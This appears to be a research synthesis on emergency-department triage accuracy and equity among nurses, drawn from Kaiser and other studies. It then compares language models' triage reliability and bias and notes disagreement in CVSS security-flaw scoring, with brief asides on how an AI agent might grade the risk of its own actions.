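Real emergency department visits don't come with a correct triage level, as written test cases do, so researchers have to construct a reference level for each visit, usually from the treatment the patient went on to receive. In one such study of 5.3 million adult visits in California, nurses chose the wrong level about a third of the time. Most of these errors were grades that were too high, but nurses also graded about a third of the sickest patients too low. Errors in both directions were more common for Black patients than for White patients.

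### How the Kaiser study built its reference levels

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments in Northern California, all part of Kaiser Permanente, a health system that also runs its own health plan. The departments were using version 4 of the ESI, which version 5 has since replaced.

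Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses listed treatments that indicate serious illness. Their top category is life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival, which includes a breathing tube, a blood transfusion, and admission to intensive care or an operating room. A death in the department also counts. The next category includes the same treatments given later, breathing support through a mask, and certain urgent drugs. "Critical treatment" below means anything in these two categories.

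Software then searched each patient's record for these treatments, counted the kinds of resource the patient had used, and applied the following rules:

| Level the nurse gave | Too low if the patient | Too high if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | used fewer than two kinds of resource and had no critical treatment |
| 2 | had life-saving treatment within an hour | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
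| 3 | had any critical treatment | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | used two or more kinds of resource, went into hospital, or had any listed treatment | used no resources |
| 5 | used any resource, went into hospital, or had any listed treatment | – |

The eight clinicians compared the software's results with patients' charts and revised the rules until the two mostly agreed. In a final test, they reviewed 200 random charts without seeing the software's results, and agreement was 96%. This is good evidence that the software applies the definitions properly, but weaker evidence that the definitions are right, because the reviewers had written them.

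Some of the rules are lenient. Levels 2 and 3 share the same test for over-triage, so a patient who needed two kinds of resource and no critical treatment counts as correctly graded at either level. The software therefore misses many needless upgrades from level 3 to level 2, which is where the ESI relies most on a nurse's judgement.

Other rules are too strict. Kaiser's records did not reliably show simple procedures or specialist consultations, so the software counted neither as a resource. If a patient with a cut hand needed only stitches, the software would mark the nurse's correct level 4 as too urgent.

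### Why 3.3% and one in three can both be true

By these definitions, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They graded 28.9% of visits too high and only 3.3% too low. But among patients who later had critical treatment, nurses had placed only 65.9% at level 1 or 2. This percentage is the scale's sensitivity, and it means nurses missed about one in three of these patients.

The two figures have different denominators. The 3.3% is a share of all visits, while the one in three is a share of the patients who needed critical treatment, and few patients do. Their number follows from three figures that Sax and colleagues give: the sensitivity, the 963,046 visits at level 1 or 2, and the 83.4% of other patients whom nurses correctly kept out of those levels. The results, rounded to the nearest thousand, are:

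| | Critical treatment | No critical treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 or 2** | 108,000 | 855,000 | 963,000 |
| **Level 3, 4 or 5** | 56,000 | 4,296,000 | 4,352,000 |
| **Total** | 164,000 | 5,151,000 | 5,315,000 |

The 56,000 missed patients are a third of the 164,000 who needed critical treatment, but only about 1% of all visits. A nurse who never used level 1 or 2 would miss all 164,000, which is still only 3% of visits. When serious cases are rare, the overall rate of under-grading is a poor measure of how well a grader catches them.

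The other two-thirds of the under-triaged visits mostly involved milder errors, such as placing a patient at level 4 who turned out to need two kinds of test. But they also included 13,278 level 2 patients who had life-saving treatment within the hour. Of all the patients who had such treatment, nurses placed 39% at level 1, 47% at level 2 and 14% at less urgent levels.

Only about one in nine patients whom nurses placed at level 1 or 2 received critical treatment. Some of the others were graded correctly, because level 2 also covers severe pain and new confusion. Still, the figure suggests that grading everyone higher to catch the missing third would also put many more patients who don't need critical treatment in the top two levels.

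A surprising share of the serious misses involved concentrated dextrose, a treatment for low blood sugar. Patients graded level 3 received it in 11,984 visits, and more than half of these patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Showing the nurse that a patient takes such a drug may be a fairly simple improvement. The ESI does not draw on the patient's medical record, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*. Some of the patients who received dextrose may have been well on arrival and become ill while they waited.

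Under-triage seems to have delayed most patients only slightly. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) analysed almost exactly the same visits in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* and found that under-triaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer than those graded correctly. Over-triaged low-acuity patients spent 42 minutes longer in the department than other low-acuity patients. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children*, the adult analysis found no increase in deaths from under-triage.

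The delay was longer for some conditions. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients with a heart attack, a tear in the aorta or bleeding around the brain. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta stayed 64 minutes longer before transfer or admission. Subtle symptoms could explain part of this, since they make a condition harder to recognise both at triage and afterwards. Heart attack patients had no meaningful delay in their first tests, probably because nurses in these departments follow a protocol for quickly recording the heart's electrical activity. Half of these patients had this test ordered within five minutes, whether or not their triage level was right.

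### Accuracy in children

*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied a similar method to 1,016,816 children's visits in the same departments. Nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of visits, too high a level in 58.5% and too low a level in 7.4%.

The adult and child error rates are not directly comparable because the definitions of serious treatment were different for children. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?*, the second most serious category for children included a lumbar puncture, repeated doses of an asthma drug, and a visit from a social worker during a stay of two hours or more.

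The SGEM's *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), a podcast episode reviewing an emergency medicine study, accepts that triage of children is often wrong. It doubts the study's exact rate because leaving out consultations and procedures could move visits between categories in either direction, and because a child who gets worse in the waiting room may look under-triaged even if the first grade was reasonable. It also criticizes the study for treating all errors alike, even though a level 4 child who belonged at level 5 has probably come to no harm.

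A later Kaiser analysis of more than a million children's visits, in the same 21 departments over the same years, supports some of this doubt. It found the same over-triage rate, 58.5%, but an under-triage rate of only 4.3%, compared with the earlier 7.4%. Kaiser Permanente does not explain the difference, but a change in definitions seems the most likely reason. Sax and colleagues cite earlier ESI studies with total error rates from 12% to 45%, depending on the definition.

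### Which patients nurses grade too low

The percentages below come from the adult study's raw counts for each racial and ethnic group. The study also estimates relative risks, which compare each group with non-Hispanic White patients after adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs, hospital and several other factors.

| Group | Correct | Too high | Too low | Adjusted risk, too high | Adjusted risk, too low |
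|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 70.9% | 26.0% | 3.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 61.4% | 34.6% | 4.0% | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 65.7% | 31.0% | 3.3% | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Asian | 69.1% | 27.8% | 3.1% | 0.98 | 1.01 |

Black patients had an 18.5% greater relative risk of under-triage than White patients (95% interval 16.9% to 20.0%). The absolute difference is small, about eight more under-triaged patients per thousand. This is based on a rate of 4.2% among White patients, which excludes over-triaged patients because the model compares under-triaged patients only with correctly graded ones.

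Black men had a 41.0% greater relative risk than White women. This comparison combines the effects of race and sex, and sex appears to contribute at least as much as race, because men overall had about a 23% greater risk than women. In their discussion, Sax and colleagues also list Hispanic patients among the groups with more errors, but the adjusted estimates show almost no difference between Hispanic and White adults. The companion study of children did find more under-triage among Black, Hispanic and Asian children than among White children.

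Black adults also had a 4.6% greater relative risk of over-triage, so the pattern includes less accurate grading as well as lower grading. If nurses had only graded every Black patient lower, over-triage would be less common among them. The raw difference in over-triage, 34.6% against 26.0%, is much larger than the adjusted one, which suggests that most of it comes from other factors in the model.

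Patients who had been in intensive care within the past month were also 37% more likely to be under-triaged, and those taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug were 30% more likely.

### When later treatment is the reference level

These studies check triage levels against the treatment doctors chose, but the triage level may influence that choice. Sax and colleagues suggest that a high level may lead doctors to do more for a patient, which would make that level look correct.

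The speed of treatment can also change whether a grade counts as wrong. The 2025 study counted a heart attack patient at level 2 as under-triaged if the patient reached the catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, within an hour of arrival. If the hospital had taken 70 minutes, the same grade would have counted as correct. At least 939 of the 2,175 patients the study classed as under-triaged were at level 2. Some of them probably received prompt care because level 2 worked as intended.

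Over-triage labels were even less reliable in that group. When two researchers reviewed 50 charts, they agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels. Some of these patients had a heart attack that ambulance staff had already diagnosed. Nurses rightly gave them level 1, but the patients passed through the department too quickly to receive critical treatment there, so the software marked the grade as too high. Sax and colleagues excluded these patients from the rest of the analysis. The problem may be much smaller for ordinary visits, given the 96% agreement in the original test.

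*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem with 74,564 visits for mental and behavioural health. The ESI handbook recommends level 2 for children who are a danger to themselves or others. The records did not capture that danger, so a suicidal teenager graded level 2 would count as over-triaged if they had normal vital signs, no severe pain and no emergency drugs. This probably explains much of the study's 57% over-triage rate.

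A reference level based on treatment can also hide unequal grading if the treatment is unequal. Suppose that two groups each contain 100 patients who need critical treatment, and that nurses grade 30 in each group too low. Doctors later recognise and treat all 30 in group A, but only 20 of the 30 in group B. A study based on treatment would count 100 critical patients in group A, with 30% graded too low, but only 90 in group B, with 22% graded too low. Triage would appear better in group B, even though the nurses were equally accurate and group B received worse care.

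There is some evidence that care differs in this way. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White adults in Boston and Ann Arbor by age, sex, main complaint and triage level. White patients were 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points more likely to have a blood count and, in Boston, 2.7 points more likely to be admitted. Black patients were about 2 points more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. The gaps are small, and their direction varies by test.

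This suggests different explanations for the two kinds of error in the Kaiser results. If doctors order slightly fewer tests for Black patients, more of those patients will use fewer than two resources and look over-triaged. The adjusted difference in over-triage is only about 1.2 percentage points, so a testing gap of the size that Chang and colleagues measured could account for a good part of it. But fewer tests and treatments would also make under-triage harder to detect, so unequal care would hide some of the excess under-triage rather than cause it.

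Sedation is one exception. The adult study counts an injected psychiatric drug as critical treatment. If staff were quicker to sedate Black patients, some of those patients would look under-triaged regardless of their condition on arrival. Hoffmann and colleagues raise a related concern that staff may perceive Black children as older or more aggressive than they are. They also note that giving one group too much or too little care can produce apparent triage errors.

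*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) found that Hispanic and Black children at level 2 or 3 were less likely to be admitted than White children at the same level. The cause is similarly uncertain, because admission rates alone can't show whether nurses graded the Hispanic and Black children too high or doctors admitted too few of them.

### Missing records and discretionary upgrades

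Some patients may look less ill than they are because nobody has diagnosed them. A researcher quoted in the Yale Daily News article *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* explains that patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, can struggle to find a doctor who accepts it. They then arrive at the emergency department with undiagnosed conditions that the nurse doesn't know about.

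The Kaiser data partly fit this explanation. Patients outside the Kaiser health plan, whose records were less complete, had a 15% greater relative risk of under-triage and a 10% greater relative risk of over-triage. Having less information should cause errors in both directions. But the same patient characteristics predicted errors when Sax and colleagues analysed only plan members, so missing records are unlikely to be the whole cause.

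Another explanation is bias in the decisions that the rules leave to nurses. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* notes that the ESI contains few objective criteria and gives nurses considerable discretion. If this explanation is right, differences between groups should be largest where nurses have the most discretion.

*Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) examines triage at one urban hospital. Nurses disproportionately sent Black and Hispanic adults to lower-acuity areas, including some who turned out to need high-acuity care. The effect was stronger for complaints that depend on the patient's own account, such as chest pain, than for those that staff can observe or measure, such as fever, or those with a set protocol, such as stroke.

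To find where on the scale the differences arise, Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) applied an automated version of the ESI rules to 1.4 million visits and compared matched patients. The differences were concentrated among patients whom the rules place at level 3 but whom nurses may raise to level 2. Biased upgrades would appear in this group, but nurses may also properly respond to things the automated rules can't take into account, such as how ill a patient looks. The result is therefore better evidence about where the differences arise than about their cause.

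An experiment can separate bias from real differences between patients. In *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), researchers filmed four cases, each with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and randomly chose which version each nurse saw. Nurses under-triaged 18% of the White patients, 22% of the Black patients and 24% of the Hispanic patients, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). After adjustment, the odds of under-triage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic as for White patients (95% interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 times as high for Black as for White patients (0.91 to 2.56).

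The direction of the results fits the bias explanation, but the evidence is weak. The result for Hispanic patients only just reaches statistical significance, and the result for Black patients does not. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part. With so few actors, differences in how they performed could also be mistaken for an effect of race or ethnicity.

Ambiguous cases do not seem to explain everything either. University of Alberta's *First Nations patients triaged as less urgent than others* (2022) describes a study of more than 11 million visits in which First Nations patients received less urgent grades than other patients even for broken arms and legs. The lead investigator, Patrick McLane, had expected such obvious injuries to get the same grades for everyone. Fractures vary in severity and pain, so nurses still have some room for judgement, but much less than with chest pain.

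Based on these studies, biased upgrades plausibly cause some of the under-triage, and they probably matter more than missing records. Unequal care makes the size of the effect hard to estimate, and none of the studies can show how much each cause contributes.

### What to expect from other scales

If a scale lets graders raise a case across a boundary but doesn't specify exactly when, grades should be least consistent just below that boundary. Details unrelated to severity should also have their largest effect there. An average over all cases could easily hide this, because most cases are nowhere near the boundary. And if graders can only use their discretion to raise a level, whoever gets fewer upgrades ends up under-graded, even if the written rules treat everyone alike.

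Removing the discretion would close that gap, but it would also prevent upgrades that patients need, probably including some that the Swedish ambulance nurses made by hand.

The corresponding test for an AI agent that asks a person only about HIGH actions would use actions that the written definitions place at MEDIUM. Researchers could change an irrelevant detail, such as a file name or the tone of the user's request, and count how often the model raises the grade to HIGH.

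The reference level for that test should not be based on what happened after the agent acted, because an action graded LOW runs without anyone examining it, and any harm it does may never be recorded. Doctors in the invented example likewise overlooked ten patients whom nurses had graded too low.

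## Do language models assign triage levels more reliably than nurses?

Whether language models assign triage levels more reliably than nurses depends on how one measures reliability. The most consistent models almost always give the same patient the same level, though others do not. Even a consistent model can be wrong every time, and in the same direction. None of the tests below shows that models are more accurate than nurses on general emergency cases, and many models rarely use the most urgent level. Models' grades also often change with details unrelated to the illness, so they don't treat patients equally.

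### Repeatability: grading the same text twice

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, sent 500 patient descriptions to Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice, with the temperature at zero. Of the 499 usable pairs of answers, only two differed, each by one level. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, ran ten openly available models five times each on 352 children's cases. Seven models gave the same level on all five runs for every case, two did so for at least 97% of cases, and the tenth, a small medical model, did so for only 4%.

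Another result in *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that some widely used models are much less consistent. Young and Matthews wrote a male and a female version of each patient, and in one condition they removed the name, age and sex from both. By their description, this should leave two identical texts, so any difference between the two grades would mean the model had graded the same text differently. At temperature zero, the grades differed in 0.5% of pairs for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.8% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek V3.1, 13.5% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 63.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Young and Matthews interpret these figures as measuring how well hiding a patient's identity reduces sensitivity to sex. Inconsistency seems a simpler explanation, especially as the differences favoured neither sex in the four less consistent models.

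Most people use models through chat products, which add some randomness. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) entered 50 written cases into six commercial products, three times each. Two urologists sorted the answers into three levels of urgency. The share of cases with the same level on all three runs ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for AQ, a Chinese health assistant. Access to tools can add more variation. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a model that searched the web before grading changed its answer across ten runs for 13 of 50 cases.

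A hospital that used one consistent model to triage every patient would remove much of the disagreement between nurses who grade the same case, but it would also repeat that model's mistakes across all its patients.

### Accuracy on hospital records

*EQUITRIAGE*, from May 2026, is one of the most detailed tests of how well models match nurses. Young and Matthews took 9,368 cases from a Boston emergency department's records for 2011 to 2019, spread across the five ESI levels and eight kinds of complaint. Each case description gave the patient's complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, along with an invented first name. Five models graded the cases and sex-swapped versions of them using four prompts, producing 374,275 grades in total.

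With the plainest prompt, which told the model to act as an experienced triage nurse, the results were:

| Model | Same level as the nurse | Within one level | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3% | 92.7% | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 37.4% | 86.1% | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.4% | 84.7% | 0.535 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 83.9% | 0.436 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.0% | 82.9% | 0.496 |

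Nurses in the Swiss and international tests matched the reference level on about 60% of written cases. Those were teaching cases with official answers, so the comparison is only rough.

All five models used level 1 too rarely. Level 1 patients made up 16.8% of the test sample (and 5.9% of eligible visits in the hospital's records), but Gemini 3 Flash assigned level 1 to only 1.6% of patients. It therefore identified at most about one in ten of the level 1 patients, and it placed 78% of them at level 2. Weighted kappa penalizes these one-level errors very little, but a system that called for help only at level 1 would very rarely do so.

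Swiss nurses also under-graded 57% of level 1 cases, so under-grading isn't unique to models. Some of the gap may come from missing information. The Boston nurses could see how a patient looked and breathed and hear the ambulance crew's report, while the models had only the written fields.

The prompt also had a large effect. When Young and Matthews asked the models to reason step by step before grading, Gemini 3 Flash put 93% of patients at level 1, and its weighted kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.006. Kappa fell by between 0.13 and 0.45 for the other four models. Young and Matthews suggest that listing a patient's risks leads a model to treat each one as a reason for more urgency. Software misreading the level in a longer answer could also produce a result as extreme as Gemini's, so the result needs checking before drawing general conclusions about reasoning.

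### When a nurse's grade is the reference level

When a model disagrees with a nurse, the model may be right. In the Kaiser study, nurses chose the wrong level in about 32% of adult visits. If the Boston nurses made errors at the same rate, a perfect model would match them on about 68% of cases.

Gemini 3 Flash, at 44%, still falls well short. To be as accurate as the nurses, it would have to have been right on at least 73% of the cases they got wrong. But it can't have been right on more than 65% of the cases they got right, because it would then have matched them more often than it did. It's possible that it did better on the cases the nurses got wrong than on those they got right, but unlikely, since the cases nurses get wrong are probably harder than average.

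Triage has no gold standard that could settle each case, as Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. Expert panels help, but their members also disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026), three senior doctors set the reference levels without seeing the nurses' grades, and they initially disagreed on 23.6% of cases.

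In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital where emergency doctors do the triage, using the doctors' grades as the reference. Agreement with the doctors, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.176 for the instant version of GPT-5 to 0.467 for DeepSeek V3.1. On average, the models graded patients as more urgent than the doctors had. The researchers excluded unusable answers, which made up between 2% and 10% of each model's output, so the models would have performed somewhat worse in practice.

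The best model in the Greek study matched the doctors on about 62% of patients, compared with 44% in *EQUITRIAGE*, but its weighted kappa was lower. The mix of patients probably explains much of this, because real visits cluster in a few levels and the Boston sample was spread across all five.

Training a model on local records brings its grades closer to the staff's. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a moderately sized model to copy the grades recorded at Bordeaux University Hospital, and it reached a weighted kappa of 0.718. They note that published figures for agreement between human experts range from 0.61 to 0.81. But a model trained this way also learns the nurses' mistakes, and reproducing them raises its kappa.

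### Grading while the evidence arrives

A nurse has to work out the triage level during a conversation, whereas a model given a finished record has everything the nurse chose to write down. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much this difference matters by giving six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 425 complete records from the Boston hospital's data. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.592 for GPT-5.5 to 0.701 for Claude.

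The researchers then used other models to turn the records into conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked the models being tested for a grade at five points in each conversation. The first point came after four turns, by which time the patient had described the main complaint. Every model scored lower at every point than it had with the full record, and scores improved little or not at all as the conversation went on.

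Srirag and colleagues edited the conversation to find out which parts mattered. Deleting the opening turns changed the first kappa by 0.02 to 0.21, and the effect persisted at later points. Deleting later parts changed almost nothing. When they moved the opening turns to the end, the final score returned to its usual value, so the models seem to rely on the complaint in those turns, wherever it appears.

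The models could find relevant evidence in the later turns. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified an average of 3.8 warning signs in common in each level 1 conversation, compared with 1.8 at level 5. But finding the signs did not lead to better grades. For the four open models, the researchers could measure the probability p that the model gave to the correct level. Over the conversation, −ln p rose by 0.74 to 1.82, so the typical probability fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value.

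The study also compared the models directly with three expert clinicians, who read 50 of the conversations and could wait for more information before choosing a level. The clinicians' weighted kappas were between 0.887 and 0.943. The models could wait too, but most committed earlier, and the best of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215.

This is the strongest evidence here that models are less accurate than trained people. Unreliable reference levels are also unlikely to explain the models' results, because the clinicians recovered those levels from the same text. The comparison is limited because three experts with time to read are not typical triage nurses. The conversations were also artificial, which may have made the correct level easier to recognise than in a real department, although the models had the same advantage. The models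 showed a similar plateau on another 50 conversations that two clinicians had written.

All six models under-graded level 1 patients at every point, and most of their answers were level 2 or 3. They agreed with each other more than with the reference levels. On the clinicians' conversations, a majority vote among the models became less accurate as they received more of the conversation.

An AI agent grading its actions during a long task may have a similar problem. The user's first request might sound harmless, and the fact that makes a command dangerous may appear many steps later. For example, a folder may turn out to contain the only copy of some data.

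### Newer models on narrower tests

Many of the models above are small or at least a year old. The most recent models with published triage results seem to be those that Cai and colleagues tested in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.8-MAX and DeepSeek V4. Measured against reference levels that specialists had set in advance, accuracy ranged from 80.7% for Claude to 94.0% for Qwen, but no difference between individual models was statistically significant.

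Four of the six models recommended the emergency department on every run of all 25 emergency cases. Claude recommended something less urgent at least once for three of those cases, and Kimi 3.0 did so for one. Most of the other errors were mix-ups between patients who needed an ordinary appointment and those who could stay at home.

These results are much better than those on hospital records, but the task was easier. The cases covered ten urological conditions and gave fairly complete information, and there were only three levels: emergency department, outpatient appointment and home. A patient who needs treatment immediately and one who can safely wait ten minutes both belong in the emergency department, so the test could not detect the most common error in *EQUITRIAGE*, which was placing level 1 patients at level 2.

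Other recent tests found more missed emergencies:

| Test | System | Matched the reference level | Serious cases graded too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory cases | ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 8% |
| Respiratory cases | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 16% |
| Respiratory cases | Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 22% |
| 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine | ChatGPT Health | – | 52% |

The respiratory results come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, with 150 answers per model, 50 of them to high-risk cases. The last row comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which examined a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some people with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with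 failing breathing, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. Tests made up mostly of textbook emergencies would not reveal this weakness.

Tests on invented cases can also overstate how accurate a system would be on real patients. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best model graded 72.1% of 233 invented cases correctly, but agreed with an existing triage algorithm on only 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. The algorithm's own errors may account for some of that drop.

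None of these newer tests had nurses grade the same cases, and none covers the strongest models released since August 2026. They suggest that recent models are good at recognising clear emergencies in complete written descriptions. No one has tested whether any current model grades ordinary emergency patients more accurately than a nurse.

### Equal treatment: swapping the patient's sex

In a swap test, researchers change one fact about a patient that should not affect urgency and keep everything else the same. Young and Matthews did this with 9,346 pairs of descriptions, changing the patient's sex and pronouns and adding a matching first name. The net shift below, calculated from the other two columns, is the share of pairs in which the woman had the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did.

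| Model | Pairs with different levels | Pairs with the woman less urgent, for each pair with the man less urgent | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

Every model changed its grade in more than 5% of swapped pairs, the limit the study set for random variation. But the share of changed grades is a poor measure of bias for the less consistent models. DeepSeek's grades differed in 12.0% of swapped pairs and in 11.9% of pairs with no identifying details. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes should affect men and women equally. By that measure, DeepSeek and Gemini disadvantaged women, and Nemotron slightly disadvantaged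 men. The small differences for the other two models could be due to chance.

The shift against women was largest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man in 10, and for Gemini the ratio was 4.8 to 1. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite evidence that in human triage, too, women with acute heart disease are more likely than men to receive a low grade.

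A prompt telling the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, at 2.12. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral, it raised the share of pairs with different levels to more than a third.

Models may learn some of this from human decisions. The model that Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained on Bordeaux's records was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the less urgent level to the female version of a patient than to the male version. When they repeated the method with the Boston data, the figure was 2.2 points. Both figures measure the same thing as the net shift in the table, where Gemini's was 1.7 points. The gap disappeared when they retrained the model on records with the signs of sex removed. They caution that such a small effect in written records does not establish that nurses treat women worse at the bedside.

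### Equal treatment: adding a detail about the patient's life

In October 2026, Aljohani and colleagues added one line to each child's case about a fact such as race, language, insurance or housing. The prompt told the models to ignore these facts. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had given the same grades each time it saw unchanged text, but it changed 53% of them when the added line was about race or language. About one in five of the new grades was more than one level away from the original. On a second set of handbook-style cases, 26% of grades changed.

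Much of the change in grades seems to come from adding any line at all. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, stating that the patient spoke English changed 19% of grades, and stating that they needed an interpreter changed 26%. But the interpreter line raised the urgency grade in 17% of cases, compared with 5% for the English line. Comparing two versions of the same fact separates the effect of its content from the effect of extra text.

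Neither size nor medical training reliably made the models steadier. A medical model with 27 billion parameters changed 72% of its grades when the researchers added a line about race or language. The steadiest model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained on triage cases, changed fewer than 5%. It still raised the urgency in every case when they added that the child was having a seizure.

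*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) studied cues that can stand in for a patient's race or income without naming either. Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each of 32 cues, such as keeping or missing medical appointments, and added them one at a time to 220 real patient records. For three-quarters of the cues, the average grade from GPT-4o mini, a small older model, differed significantly between the two sentences. Some cues shifted the grade in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable, so merely mentioning the topic seemed to matter.

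Some of the cues could be medically relevant, so not all of these shifts are bias. A patient who left hospital within the past two weeks, for example, may well be at higher risk. But even a reasonable cue can lead to unequal grades. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and in the hospital's data White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level. A model could therefore favour White patients on average without any information about race.

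Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes a larger study by UT Southwestern Medical Center, based on records from Stanford and the same Boston hospital. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked models which to prioritise. They then changed a single detail. Across 221,556 tests, a stigmatising detail moved some patients who were about to get worse down the queue. The researchers judged the models against what later happened to the patients, so errors in the nurses' grades cannot explain this result.

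Changing the patient's race or sex made no significant difference to ChatGPT Health's advice, although the test was too small to rule out differences that matter. A friend or relative playing down the symptoms had a much larger effect. In borderline cases, the odds that the advice would change were 11.7 times as high (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

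Nurses also grade some groups less accurately than others, but most of that evidence comes from hospital records, so it can't be compared directly with the results of swap tests. The filmed cases were closer to a swap test for nurses, but their results were too uncertain to show whether nurses or models are more even-handed. A fair comparison would give the same swapped cases to nurses and models, and repeat some cases unchanged to measure ordinary inconsistency.

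## How consistently do people and models grade harm outside medicine?

Grading security flaws in software is the closest human equivalent to grading an agent's risky actions. Specialists grade flaws by the damage an attacker could do, and organisations use the grades to decide which flaws to fix first. On some basic questions, the specialists disagree almost as often as they would by guessing, and many change their grades within a year. People who rate harmful text and images also disagree, partly because they hold different values. When language models rate the same content twice, their average grades usually change little, but rewording the instructions can change their grades a great deal.

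### How a software flaw gets its level

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each security flaw a score from 0 to 10. The grader answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much confidential data could leak, and a formula calculates the score from the answers. Scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are rated low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10 critical.

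One answer can move a flaw across a boundary. Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet easily plant code in a web page, with a minor effect on the secrecy and accuracy of data and none on availability. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, its score depends on two further questions:

| | Damage stays within the flawed component | Damage spreads beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| **A user must do something first** | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
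| **No user needs to do anything** | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

Practitioners often disagree on exactly these two questions. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to grade four flaws each. They had used the system for an average of 6.5 years. The study focused on three questions that experts had called difficult, and used the official CVSS documents to determine the correct answers:

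| Question | Flaw | Correct answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Google Chrome flaw | Network | About 70% |
| | Adobe Acrobat flaw | Local | About 60% |
| | Intercepted traffic | Network | About 60% |
| Must a user do something? | Malicious code in a link | Yes | 76% |
| | Malicious code stored on a page | Yes | 58% |
| Does the damage spread? (called Scope) | Both malicious-code flaws | Yes | About 40% |
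| | Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | No | About 60% |

For each flaw, about 60% of participants answered on Scope that the damage would not spread, which was wrong for both malicious-code flaws. Two participants chosen at random would give the same answer about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if they had guessed at random.

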